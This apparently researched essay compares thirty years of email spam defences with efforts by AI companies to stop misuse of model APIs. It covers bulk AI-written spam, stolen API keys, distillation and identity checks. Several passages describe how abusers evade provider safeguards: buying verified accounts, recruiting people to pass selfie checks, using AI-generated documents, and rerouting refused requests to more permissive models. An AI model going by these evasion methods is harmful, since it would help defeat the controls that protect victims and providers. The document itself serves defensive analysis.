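# Lessons from email spam control for preventing abuse of AI model APIs

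## How email spam and misuse of model APIs work

Email spam is unsolicited bulk mail, most of it meant to sell something or cheat the recipient. Network operators, software companies, courts and volunteers have fought it since the mid-1990s, and researchers have measured a good deal of what that effort achieved. Companies that sell access to AI models now face a similar problem. Their customers use a *model API*, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to an AI model running on the seller's computers. The seller, called the *provider* (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples), often knows little about who a customer is or where the model's answers end up. Some users run scams, some break into other people's computers, and some run up charges on accounts they stole.

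How much of what we learned from email spam applies to model APIs depends on how the two systems work. The easiest way to see this is to follow one email and one API request from start to finish.

### One spam message

No single organization owns email. A message goes from the author's program to a mail server, which looks up the server responsible for the recipient's address and sends the message there using a shared protocol, SMTP. The recipient's *mailbox provider* (Gmail, say, or an employer's IT department) runs that second server and decides whether to put the message in the inbox, put it in the junk folder or not deliver it. *Internet Mail Architecture* (Crocker, 2009) describes a service with "many independent operators", whose servers can exchange mail without prior arrangement. Crocker regards this openness as a core benefit of email because it lets strangers write to anyone, but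 it also lets spammers do so.

*Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced what happens after spam is delivered, which had been poorly understood. Between August and October 2010, the team gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites and made more than 100 purchases. One example begins on 27 October with a message advertising an "official" Viagra site. It came from Grum, a *botnet*, or network of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal operator. A picture of pills and prices in the message linked to a domain name registered nine days earlier. The machine that translated the name into a network address was in China, and the web server was in Brazil. The site was a shop called Pharmacy Express, a brand of the Russian business Mailien. A machine in Turkey served the checkout page. The buyer's bank then sent the money to a bank in Azerbaijan,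 the shop's *acquiring bank*, which accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

The spammer owned hardly any of this. Mailien was an *affiliate programme*: it supplied the shop, arranged payment and shipping, and paid a commission to whoever brought in a buyer. Levchenko and colleagues put the usual commission at 30 to 50 per cent of the sale. Spammers could rent the botnet too. The one thing left for them to supply was traffic, and the arithmetic of traffic is simple. Suppose a spammer sends *N* messages, filters stop a fraction *f* of them, a fraction *b* of the delivered messages lead to a purchase, and each purchase earns a commission *m*. Then

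income = *N* × (1 − *f*) × *b* × *m*

and the business survives as long as income exceeds the cost of sending, and as long as some bank will take the card payments. A filter that improves from stopping 90 per cent of messages to stopping 99 per cent cuts the spammer's income to a tenth. The spammer's obvious reply is to send ten times as many.

### Thirty years of defences

Around 2000, one spammer might have run the mailing, the website and the shipping. The division of labour behind the Viagra envelope developed later, partly in response to pressure from defenders.

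- 1992: Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, two computer scientists, propose that a sender's computer should solve a small puzzle for every message, as a kind of postage.
- 1994: Two immigration lawyers advertise on more than 6,000 discussion groups of Usenet, an early internet forum, and the word "spam" spreads.
- 1996–1997: Jason Rennie releases an early filter that sorts mail by its words. Paul Vixie starts the first widely used blocklist of network addresses that send spam.
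- 2002–2003: The programmer Paul Graham's essay "A Plan for Spam" popularises filters that learn from each user's own mail. The United States passes its first federal spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act.
- From 2003: Spammers respond to the filters and the law by building automated networks, a turn that Brunton, in *Spam*, traces through the rest of the decade. Operators meanwhile close the misconfigured servers that had been forwarding mail for anyone, and this too pushes spammers towards botnets.
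- 2006–2012: Engineers publish three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, that let a receiving server check which domain a message really came from.
- 2008–2012: Network companies cut off hosts that control botnets, and brand owners begin to go after the banks behind spam-advertised shops.
- 2024–2025: Google and Yahoo, and then Microsoft, require bulk senders to authenticate their mail.

No entry on this list ended spam. Several of them changed who sent it and how.

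### One API request

To use a model API, a customer opens an account and arranges to pay. OpenAI's *How can I set up prepaid billing?* explains how to buy credit and have usage drawn from it. The next step, in OpenAI's *Developer quickstart*, is to create an *API key*, a secret string that the provider uses to identify and bill the account. Anyone who has the key can run up charges on the account, which is why OpenAI warns customers not to share it. The customer's software sends text together with the key. The provider's computers check the key, run the model on the text and send back an answer. The provider charges for both the text and the answer by the *token*, a unit of roughly three quarters of an English word, and can't see what happens to the answer after sending it.

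SentinelOne's *AkiraBot* describes a program of that name that posts advertisements through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. The program sends a site's text and a template to OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, which returns a sales pitch that mentions what the business does. The instructions describe the model as a helpful assistant for marketing messages. Because every pitch is different, a filter that looks for repeated wording would catch few of them. From September 2024, the program targeted more than 400,000 sites and posted to at least 80,000. It advertised a search-ranking service for about $30 a month, which 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam* calls a scam.

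OpenAI received many requests for short, polite advertisements, which plenty of honest customers also request. The evidence of abuse was outside those requests, in the contact forms, the tools for bypassing CAPTCHAs, and the constantly changing domain names. SentinelOne, a security company, found it by examining copies of the program, each of which contained one of the same two API keys. OpenAI said it had disabled the key. The harm often occurs outside the system where the model generates text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers typically combine models with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different steps.

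Spam was among the earliest abuses of a commercial language model. When OpenAI opened its API with GPT-3 in June 2020, its staff worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. They capped the length of the model's answers because they thought propagandists would want long articles, but a trial later showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped "hundreds of actors" with a much wider range of purposes, including "spam promotions for dubious medical products" and the role-playing of racist fantasies. It gives no count for each purpose, so people outside the company cannot tell what share of these actors were sending such spam.

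### Four types of misuse

Misuse of model APIs has since become too varied for a single term to describe. The table groups types of misuse by the features that determine whether defences from email can be applied to them.

| Type | Requests needed | Who pays for the model | Who is harmed | Is money made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk content: spam, scams, influence campaigns | Thousands to millions | The abuser, or a client such as a government | The people who receive it | Usually; influence campaigns live on a client's budget |
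| Help with hacking | Often many, though one break-in may be enough | The abuser, or the owner of a stolen key | The organisation attacked and the people in its records | Often, through extortion or the sale of data; not in spying or protest |
| Rare catastrophic help, such as with biological weapons | Possibly very few | The abuser or a sponsor | Potentially the public at large | Not as a rule |
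| Theft of access or capability | From a few to more than 100 million | The owner of a stolen key, or the thief through false accounts | The key's owner and the provider | Yes, by resale or by saved development costs |

The best recent evidence on all four types comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases are a good guide to scale but not to how common each type is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

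For bulk content the scale can be startling. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were Claude playing a part. In two weeks of April 2026 the model wrote some 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or up to about 94 for each person. Grum sent the same pitch to everyone; here each target got a conversation, and paid for it by buying in-app coins to keep messaging. Influence campaigns also want quantity, but nobody has to buy anything. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who ordered short comments in batches, one group of them probably working for Chinese provincial governments. Most of the posts drew little or no response. (These were users of the ChatGPT app and not API customers, but the work is the same.)

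Hacking is harder to measure in requests, because an attacker now gives a goal to an AI *agent*, a model that runs commands and reacts to the results by itself, and the agent may call the model thousands of times. The attacker's aim is to get in. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic tracked a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks and took about 140,000 records, some containing people's political opinions, for no evident profit. By contrast, a Russian-speaking group that had broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data.

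There is little evidence of AI models helping people work toward catastrophic harm. Anthropic found scientists in countries it does not serve using Claude for research on dangerous viruses. One had the model draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Another exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu, and got what Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical help from Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The cases show that potentially consequential work may take an afternoon or a month of model use, and either amount would be too small to stand out in the traffic of a mid-sized software company.

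Theft differs from the other three types in its victim. In *stolen-key abuse*, also called LLMjacking, criminals collect API keys that customers have left exposed in public code or that malware has copied from their machines, and then use or sell them. The thief gets free computing, and the provider's records attribute the use to the customer. Because the types classify acts rather than people, the French activist's month-long campaign, which ran entirely on such keys, counts as theft for its use of the keys and as hacking for its results. Thieves may also want to copy the model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. The largest unauthorised case Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

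### Where the two systems differ

Anyone can run a mail server, so nobody has ever been able to control who can use email. A mailbox provider can refuse a spammer's mail, but it cannot remove the spammer from email altogether. A closed model has one operator, which can decide who gets access and can revoke it. In its first years, OpenAI kept a waiting list for its API, reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much they could use. It dropped the waiting list only once it felt able to catch misuse.

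This is a real advantage, but a limited one, because a ban covers only one provider's models. Anthropic found that when Claude refused virologists' requests on one unauthorised research platform, the platform's developer routed such requests to a more permissive competitor. There are also *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. As with email, anyone who wants to can then become an operator.

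Spam filters and API providers also protect different people. A spam filter protects the mailbox provider's own users, who want the spam gone and help by marking what it missed. An API provider polices its paying customers on behalf of strangers. When it misses a scam, the victim is someone it has never dealt with, who probably doesn't know which model wrote the messages and so can't complain to the right company. An honest customer blocked by mistake (a *false positive*) complains the same day. Abuse is also harder for an API provider to see. In the dating-app case, the instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companionship app, and no single conversation revealed that the users had been told they were talking to humans. The provider's interests align as closely as a mailbox provider's only in cases of theft, where the loss falls on the provider or its customer.

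The last difference is that spammers need volume, while some people who misuse a model API need only one dangerous answer. A spam filter that blocks 99 per cent of messages removes 99 per cent of the spammer's income, which is enough to ruin the business. If a model's safeguard stops 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300, which may take less than a day. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because each refused attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the account and close it, and a serious project, such as a break-in or a laboratory programme, generally needs many useful answers.

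## Proving who is sending: email authentication and customer identity checks

Whoever writes an email can put any address in its From line. SMTP has no means of checking it, and for more than two decades a spammer could write as a bank, a tax office or the recipient's own employer. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, closed much of that gap. They provide *authentication*, meaning proof of who sent a message, which is no evidence that the sender is honest. Sellers of AI models have gone further and adopted the *identity check*, in which a provider verifies the real person or company behind an account. (Banks know it as "know your customer", or KYC.)

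### One message, three checks

Suppose a bank uses its domain, examplebank.com, to email a customer about a new statement. The bank has already published three records in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory where computers look up internet names.

- The SPF record (Sender Policy Framework) lists the network addresses of the servers that may send the bank's mail.
- The DKIM record (DomainKeys Identified Mail) holds a public key. The bank's servers keep the matching private key secret and sign every outgoing message with it.
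- The DMARC record (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) contains the bank's wishes about mail that fails the checks, and an address for reports.

*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sender addresses in every message, the "envelope" address that mail servers use and the From address that the customer sees. When the message arrives, the customer's mailbox provider takes three steps.

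1. It takes the domain from the envelope, fetches that domain's SPF record and looks for the sending server's address on the list.
2. It finds the name of the signing domain in the signature, fetches that domain's public key, and confirms that the signature is valid and that nobody changed the signed text on the way.
3. It compares the domains that passed these checks with the domain in the From line. If either one matches, the message passes DMARC.

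DMARC catches forgers by comparing the domain in the From address with the domains that SPF and DKIM checked. Someone who writes as examplebank.com can put their own domain on the envelope and sign with their own key, and SPF and DKIM will both pass. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current version of the standard, give this as the reason for requiring a match: any domain owner, "even a bad actor", can publish an SPF record and get a pass. DMARC fails because the forger's domain isn't the bank's. The match is usually loose. Mail from news.examplebank.com can count as the bank's because the same organisation controls both names, and nearly all domain owners find this sufficient.

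When a message fails, the mailbox provider checks the bank's DMARC record to see how the bank wants it handled. With *none*, the bank states no preference. With *quarantine*, it asks the provider to treat the message as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder, and with *reject*, it asks the provider to refuse the message. Providers may ignore these requests, and they have reason to be careful because genuine mail can fail too. A server that forwards the bank's message isn't on the bank's list of approved servers, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the signature. Länge and colleagues therefore advise domain owners to start with *none*, read the reports that receivers send back, fix whatever is failing in their own mail, and only then move to *reject*.

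### Why spam passes too

None of this hinders a spammer who owns a domain. The owner of examplebank-support.com can publish all three records as easily as the bank, and a spammer selling pills doesn't need to impersonate anyone. Herr and Levine place lookalike domains and false display names outside the standard's scope. Many mail programs show the display name, such as "Example Bank", in place of the address.

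In Cloudflare's *2023 Phishing Threats Report* (2023), 89 per cent of unwanted messages had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this figure because it sells filters that use other signals. The figure is also generous because passing any one check was enough, so it seems to include forged messages that passed SPF only for the forger's own domain. Even so, it makes it hard to regard authentication as a spam filter.

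Authentication gave spam filters a domain name they could rely on. When anyone could forge a From line, a mailbox provider that blamed the domain in it for spam would often have punished the victim of the forgery. Herr and Levine explain that with DMARC, the receiver can credit or blame a domain for mail that passes, and should leave the domain's reputation alone when mail fails. According to Yahoo's *FAQs*, when a user marks a message as spam, Yahoo can report the complaint to the domain that signed it, if the domain's owner has enrolled. Yahoo no longer offers these reports by network address. A spammer can still abandon a domain with a bad reputation and register another (newly registered domains featured in 30 per cent of the threats Cloudflare detected), but the new domain starts without a good reputation.

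### The bulk-sender rules

For years authentication was voluntary, and many senders didn't use it. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, credits that rule with a 75 per cent fall in unauthenticated messages reaching users, and announces stricter requirements for large senders. Yahoo adopted similar requirements, and Microsoft followed a year later.

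| | Gmail | Yahoo | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a bulk sender | A domain sending close to 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours to personal accounts | A domain sending "a significant volume"; Yahoo names no number | A domain sending more than 5,000 messages a day |
| In force from | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| What can happen to mail that fails | Temporary or permanent rejection, or the spam folder | The spam folder or rejection | Rejection |

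All three require SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, though the DMARC policy can be set to *none*. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, advertising must also carry a one-click unsubscribe button, and the share of messages that users report as spam should stay below 0.1 per cent and never reach 0.3 per cent. For a sender with 5,000 messages a day reaching users' inboxes, those limits are five and fifteen complaints a day. Above 0.3 per cent, delivery gets worse and the sender loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3 per cent for seven days.

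Two details of Google's threshold matter later for AI. Google adds up everything sent from one primary domain, so 2,500 messages from a company's main address and 2,500 from its promotions address make 5,000. A domain that reaches the threshold once also remains a bulk sender permanently. Without these rules, a sender could avoid bulk-sender status by splitting its mail or pausing for a day. Yahoo doesn't disclose its own threshold. Whatever the motive, this also makes evasion harder, because senders don't know what number to stay under.

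Google and Microsoft have both made enforcement stricter. Google started gradually and has been rejecting more non-compliant mail since November 2025. Microsoft first planned to send failing messages to the junk folder, and its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describe that as the first step. But Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes the company's decision to reject them instead, partly to avoid confusing senders and recipients about why a message was in the junk folder. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, a help page for senders whose mail has bounced, also describes rejection.

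The rules reduced unauthenticated mail, as intended. Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion, according to Google figures reported by Forbes and in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services. These figures don't measure harm, and a spammer who set up the three authentication records in January 2024 would have contributed to the drop. Wen (2024) gives the closest figure for harm in *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Gmail users reported 35 per cent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Wen attributes this decrease to security features launched that year and describes new AI filters at length, so it is unclear how much the sender rules contributed.

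Senders mostly did only what the rules required. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, analysed the public records of the million most popular domains in July 2026. Adoption rose abruptly when the 2024 rules began, and 458,467 of the domains now publish a DMARC record. Only 46.9 per cent of those, about 215,000 or roughly one in five of the million, request that receivers quarantine or reject all failing mail. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, contains only a version number and the policy *none*.

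Berezin's conclusion that such a record "protects nobody" is right about forgery, since the owner has asked receivers to do nothing about forged mail. But the rules are more useful than this suggests, because a receiver can still check whether mail passes and keep a reputation for the domain. A policy of *none* gave the mailbox providers most of what they needed if they mainly wanted names they could trust.

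### What providers ask of their customers

Model APIs avoided the forgery problem from the start, because nobody can make requests in an account's name without its API key. But the key does not identify the person behind the account. Email authentication was designed to verify only domains, while AI companies have been introducing checks on the people behind accounts in stages.

The lightest checks come at registration. According to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Anthropic asks for a phone number and for a payment card from a supported country with a matching billing address. OpenAI added a stricter check in April 2025, when it began requiring organisations that wanted its most advanced models to submit a government-issued ID from a supported country, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

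By autumn 2026 OpenAI had split customer verification into two procedures, described in its *API Organization Verification*. In business verification, a company supplies its legal name, its address and, on request, a tax or registration number and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public records. In identity verification, a person photographs a physical ID and may have to take a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation, and several attempts may lead to a block. OpenAI may require either or both procedures before it gives access to certain products or models. Customers who don't pass keep the access they already had.

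Anthropic began asking selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a rollout for "a few use cases", in which users may see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of a routine integrity check. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that some new accounts now go through the check.

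Qian reports that since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to any entity more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the entity operates. Before that, a Chinese firm could get access through a foreign subsidiary. A selfie check would not have prevented this, because the subsidiary's staff are real people with real passports.

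Anthropic lists legal obligations among its reasons for checking customers' identities, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* cites "compliance and security measures", but neither company names a statute that obliges it to identify every customer. Both check only some customers, which they would be unlikely to do if the law required them to check everyone, so the choice of whom to check, at least, looks like company policy.

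### The price of a false identity

Merchants sell ways around each of these checks. Qian describes a supply chain in which some sell accounts in bulk, others sell phone numbers or cards, and hardly anyone runs the whole operation. People use AI-generated documents and faces to get past photo checks. Based on informal conversations and desk research, Qian also describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit real people to complete a verification.

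Such recruits may not cost much. Qian cites the precedent of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises so that each can register only once. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold on a black market for under $30. That figure is second-hand and comes from a different system, so the price of a verified Claude account could be higher or lower, but it is still useful as a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

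Thirty dollars matters little to someone who needs one account, but the expense adds up in a *Sybil attack*, in which one actor poses as many by opening many accounts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models. If each face costs $30 and can be used for only one account, a network of that size would cost up to $600,000 to set up, and its operators would have to pay again for every account Anthropic closed. A large AI company could afford that, but a reseller with thin margins might not. Because the expense grows with the number of accounts, the check most affects bulk operations and distillation.

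Identity checks do less against the other types of misuse. AkiraBot used two API keys to write its advertisements, so its operators would have needed only one or two borrowed identities to continue. A thief who uses a stolen key benefits from whatever checks the owner has passed. If every account that the French-speaking activist exploited had been verified with a passport and a selfie, the records would have shown the victims' faces. Customers of a resale proxy, a service that forwards requests through its own accounts, never go through the provider's check.

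Like a DMARC pass, a verified name also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Anthropic still bans verified accounts, for instance for repeated breaches of its usage policy. Verification helps after the abuse, because a banned customer can't simply verify again with the same face, and a victim or a court has a name to start from.

Qian is more pessimistic, arguing that blocking access "rarely stops determined users" and mostly creates profitable markets. Qian has a point, and these markets also harm the people they recruit. If someone sells the use of their face to open a Claude account, it can later be used to open a fraudulent bank account, and the seller will have to answer for it. But every spam defence also created a market for getting round it, and spammers who had to pay for those services were still worse off than spammers who didn't. Qian's objection holds if the harm to the people recruited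 outweighs the abuse prevented, but nobody has measured either.

### What honest customers pay

Most people asked to verify their identity have done nothing wrong, and their most common worry is privacy. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported users' fears about what would happen to their data. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026), the process creates a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data.

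Anthropic answers that its contractor, Persona Identities, stores the images on Persona's systems rather than Anthropic's, though Anthropic staff can view them there when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the images, to collect no more than it needs, and to share them with nobody else unless the law requires it. These limits are sensible, but another company still holds images of people's passports and faces, and people can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password.

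Another problem is that some people lack the required documents. Both companies require a physical, government-issued photo ID and refuse digital IDs, even those issued by a government. OpenAI also accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which should help many migrants, but only from supported countries. *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows how unclear the rules can be to applicants. One user asked whether a Russian ID would be accepted. The reply was that the checking system seemed to have a category for Russian internal passports, that Russia was not a supported country, and that the official help amounted to "try it out and see".

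Attempting verification is risky because one rejection can make an organisation ineligible to try again. A reply on the same forum confirmed this to a developer posting as ryanlldridge, who had submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical document and been rejected. In the title of another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer attributed the lockout to a language mismatch in the software that reads the document. Support suggested continuing without verification, but the developer replied that this would not help because the work required the blocked models.

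OpenAI says it cannot manually override a result, and it gives no further details of a decision. Anthropic's written policy is more forgiving. It allows several attempts, offers a help form to people who use them up, and has a separate appeal for people who think they were wrongly banned. A few forum posts can't show how often honest developers fail these checks, but they do show that developers working alone have the least room for error. Such a developer may have only one document and, at OpenAI, perhaps only one attempt, while a large company has registration papers and a legal department.

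In email, rules that a large sender can meet in an afternoon can finally persuade a small one to give up running its own server. Berezin found that the share of popular domains with mail service that ran their own servers fell from 44.6 per cent in 2016 to 22.4 per cent in July 2026, when Google and Microsoft received the mail for 38.6 per cent. Much of that decline is surely due to convenience, and it began long before the bulk-sender rules. Still, Berezin describes small operators struggling to get their mail accepted in "a world tuned for the big two".

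### Checks for everyone or for a few

Gmail compromised by asking a little of every sender and more of the large ones. A provider can do the same, and it will turn away fewer honest customers than if it ran strict checks on everyone. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 1,000 of them abusive, and 2 per cent of honest people fail a photo check through bad luck or the wrong papers. Checking everyone turns away about 20,000 honest customers. If warning signs pick out 50,000 accounts, including 800 of the abusive ones, checking only those turns away about 1,000 honest customers but leaves 200 abusers unchecked. The numbers are invented, but the proportions won't change much as long as abusers are rare and the warning signs are any good.

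Everything depends on those signs. Qian mentions still being able to use Claude from mainland China without triggering the identity check.

Volume is a good trigger for checks against spam, because a spammer who sends little earns little. It would also catch much bulk content generation and distillation, if the provider knows which accounts to count together. Gmail can add up a company's subdomains because they visibly share a parent domain. Twenty thousand accounts under 20,000 names have no such visible link, and each may stay far below any threshold. The best argument for checking everyone at least lightly is that a per-customer limit does little unless the provider can tell whether many accounts belong to one customer. Phone numbers and payment cards are a poor way to tell, but providing them is very little trouble for honest customers.

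For the rarest and worst misuse, the identity check has to depend on what the customer wants to do rather than on volume, because the dangerous request may be an account's first. OpenAI already does this in part by tying verification to particular models and features, and Anthropic by tying it to "certain capabilities".

Vetted access takes the idea furthest, with the provider keeping a risky capability closed by default and opening it to people who can show a good reason for needing it. This suits cybersecurity, because an attacker and a tester hired by the system's owner may both ask for a way into the same server software. The provider can tell them apart by their employer and contract, but not by the wording of the request. Confirming identity alone isn't enough for this. OpenAI warns that even after verification, some programmes require a separate review, approved users and the right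 account, and that approval for one product may not carry over to another.

Mailbox providers have been wary of anything similar. Yahoo keeps no list of approved senders with guaranteed delivery, and it doesn't promise inbox placement even to senders it has reviewed. It doesn't need such a list because it can judge senders by how recipients react to their mail. An AI provider that waited to see how a working break-in tool was used would be acting too late, so it has to decide whom to trust beforehand, on weaker evidence. As a result, independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them may be denied access, and a vetted user's key becomes well worth stealing.

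## Judging senders by their record: blocklists and account reputation

A mailbox provider that knows where a message came from can use a *reputation system*, which records each sender's past behaviour, to decide what to do with the message. Spam fighters built the first reputation systems around network addresses, nearly a decade before SPF and DKIM, because the connecting server's address was the one detail a spammer could not easily forge.

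### One address, one lookup

In 1997 the internet engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began keeping a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam. According to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), they first distributed it as a feed for routers, which dropped all traffic from those addresses. Many network managers wanted to block mail but couldn't use a router feed, so Rand and Vixie also published the list through the DNS, the directory that every mail server already consults. Lists published this way are called DNS blocklists.

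Suppose a server at the address 192.0.2.99 connects to deliver a message, and the receiving server uses a blocklist named bad.example.com.

1. The receiving server reverses the four numbers of the address and adds the name of the list, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
2. It looks that name up in the DNS, as it would look up a website.
3. If the address is on the list, the answer is a conventional value, usually 127.0.0.2, often with a line of text giving the reason. If the address isn't on the list, the DNS has no entry under that name.
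4. After a positive answer, the server either refuses the connection or adds points to a spam score that also reflects other evidence.

The server remembers recent answers, so repeat checks cost almost nothing.

Anyone can publish a blocklist. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) puts the number of public lists at more than 700. An operator may list an address because it sent mail to a *spam trap* (an unused mailbox for which nobody requested mail), because a user complained, or because a test showed that the server forwards mail for strangers. Some operators have listed people who insulted them. Lewis and Sergeant don't object to this if the operator discloses it openly. They consider a list a published opinion, and hold the administrator who chooses to act on it responsible for the mail it blocks.

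Most listings should also expire automatically. If an automated list detects spam within minutes, its entries can expire quickly, because a server that is still sending spam will soon be listed again. For the same reason, some lists remove any address on request, "no questions asked", and relist it if it sends more spam. Operators who review requests by hand should answer within two days and must answer within seven. Lewis and Sergeant also rule out charging for removal, which they compare to a protection racket.

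The first blocklist seriously disrupted spammers who used fixed addresses. They responded by sending their mail through other people's badly secured servers, and volunteers built new lists of those servers.

### From addresses to domains

A record tied to an IP address works well when one spammer runs one server, but badly when a thousand businesses send newsletters through the same mailing company. A DKIM signature lets the receiver keep a record for each domain instead, and that record still applies when the domain moves to a different server. The big mailbox providers calculate such scores privately, from signals such as complaints, mail sent to mailboxes that don't exist, and messages that users move out of the spam folder.

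Because spammers keep registering new domains, a sudden burst of mail from a new domain looks suspicious. Honest senders therefore *warm up* a new domain. They might send a few hundred messages on the first day, to the customers most likely to welcome them, and raise the number over several weeks while watching for rejections. A spammer can do the same, but the few hundred messages the domain can safely send at first earn almost nothing, and recipients have weeks to complain before it can send many more.

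When a recipient clicks "report spam", the mailbox provider counts a complaint against the sender. Some providers, including Yahoo, also report each complaint to the sender through what is called a *feedback loop*, while Gmail gives senders only overall rates. A mailing company can use individual reports to find the one client who bought a list of addresses and close that client's account, which the mailbox provider can't do. Spammers can also use the reports to remove the people who complain and keep mailing everyone else.

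### Mail blocked by mistake

Some blocklists cover a whole range of addresses when only a few of them have sent spam, on the theory that the neighbouring addresses will send spam too. Others list any address whose spam exceeds some threshold, even though honest people may be using the same server. Lewis and Sergeant accept some "collateral damage" as inevitable and ask only that operators disclose how aggressive their lists are.

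Some failures were much larger. Several operators closed their lists by listing every address on the internet, sometimes without warning, to get rid of the remaining users. Any server still consulting such a list refused all its incoming mail. Levine describes similar results when a new owner registered an abandoned list's domain name and set it up to answer every query. By convention, lists must now always contain the test address 127.0.0.2 and never contain 127.0.0.1, so a mail server can check that a list still works and hasn't begun to block everyone.

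Small mail operators suffer most from wrongful listings. A small company that rents a server may inherit an IP address that the previous tenant used for spam, or share an address range with a spammer. A receiver can block that company's server with little effect on its own users, who would quickly complain if it blocked Gmail's servers. Complaint rates also put small senders at a disadvantage. If a company sends 200 messages a day, one complaint gives it a rate of 0.5 per cent, well above the 0.3 per cent limit that Google sets for bulk senders.

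### What a new identity costs

A bad reputation only hurts senders who can't easily switch to a new identity. If a new address, domain or account costs almost nothing, an abuser can drop the old one and start again. Every reputation system has this weakness. Receivers can respond by distrusting all newcomers, as they do when they make new domains increase their sending volume gradually, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

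A simple rule shows how much a reputation system has to achieve. Suppose an abuser extracts a value *v* from an account each day, the account lasts *T* days before the provider suspends it, and a new one costs *c*. Buying accounts remains profitable as long as

*v* × *T* > *c*

The defender can reduce *v* by limiting what new accounts may do, reduce *T* by detecting abuse sooner, or raise *c* by making registration harder. If a fraction *d* of the accounts no longer work when the buyer gets them, each working account costs the buyer *c* / (1 − *d*).

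The best measurements of *c* come from Twitter. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 fake accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Krebs on Security (2013) and SC Magazine both put the total at about $5,000. The median price was 4 cents an account. Merchants delivered 70 per cent of orders within a day, and some promised to replace faulty accounts for 48 hours. The merchants got past Twitter's defences with huge pools of network addresses, cheap email accounts and services that solve CAPTCHAs. When Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA, 92 per cent of their attempts failed, but they tried again.

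Twitter suspended accounts mostly for visible misbehaviour, such as posting spam links. Unsold accounts did nothing visible, and Twitter caught only 8 per cent of the dormant accounts that the team bought. Merchants could therefore register accounts long before selling them, and they advertised the accounts' age as an advantage. The median age was 31 days, and one merchant's accounts were typically almost a year old.

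Thomas and colleagues instead looked for signs of automated registration. Merchants used software that built names in recognisable patterns, skipped steps that real people usually take, and filled in forms unusually fast, in one seller's case within a second. A classifier based on these signs recognised 95 per cent of the accounts the team had bought, and almost all of a sample of the accounts it flagged across Twitter proved to be fake. Twitter then suspended several million accounts. The team immediately bought 14,067 more, and 90 per cent were suspended by the time they arrived. "All of the stock got suspended", one merchant said, adding that every other seller had the same problem.

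Two weeks later the figure had fallen to 54 per cent because the merchants had registered new accounts. The researchers had warned that the classifier would not stay accurate once merchants adapted to it.

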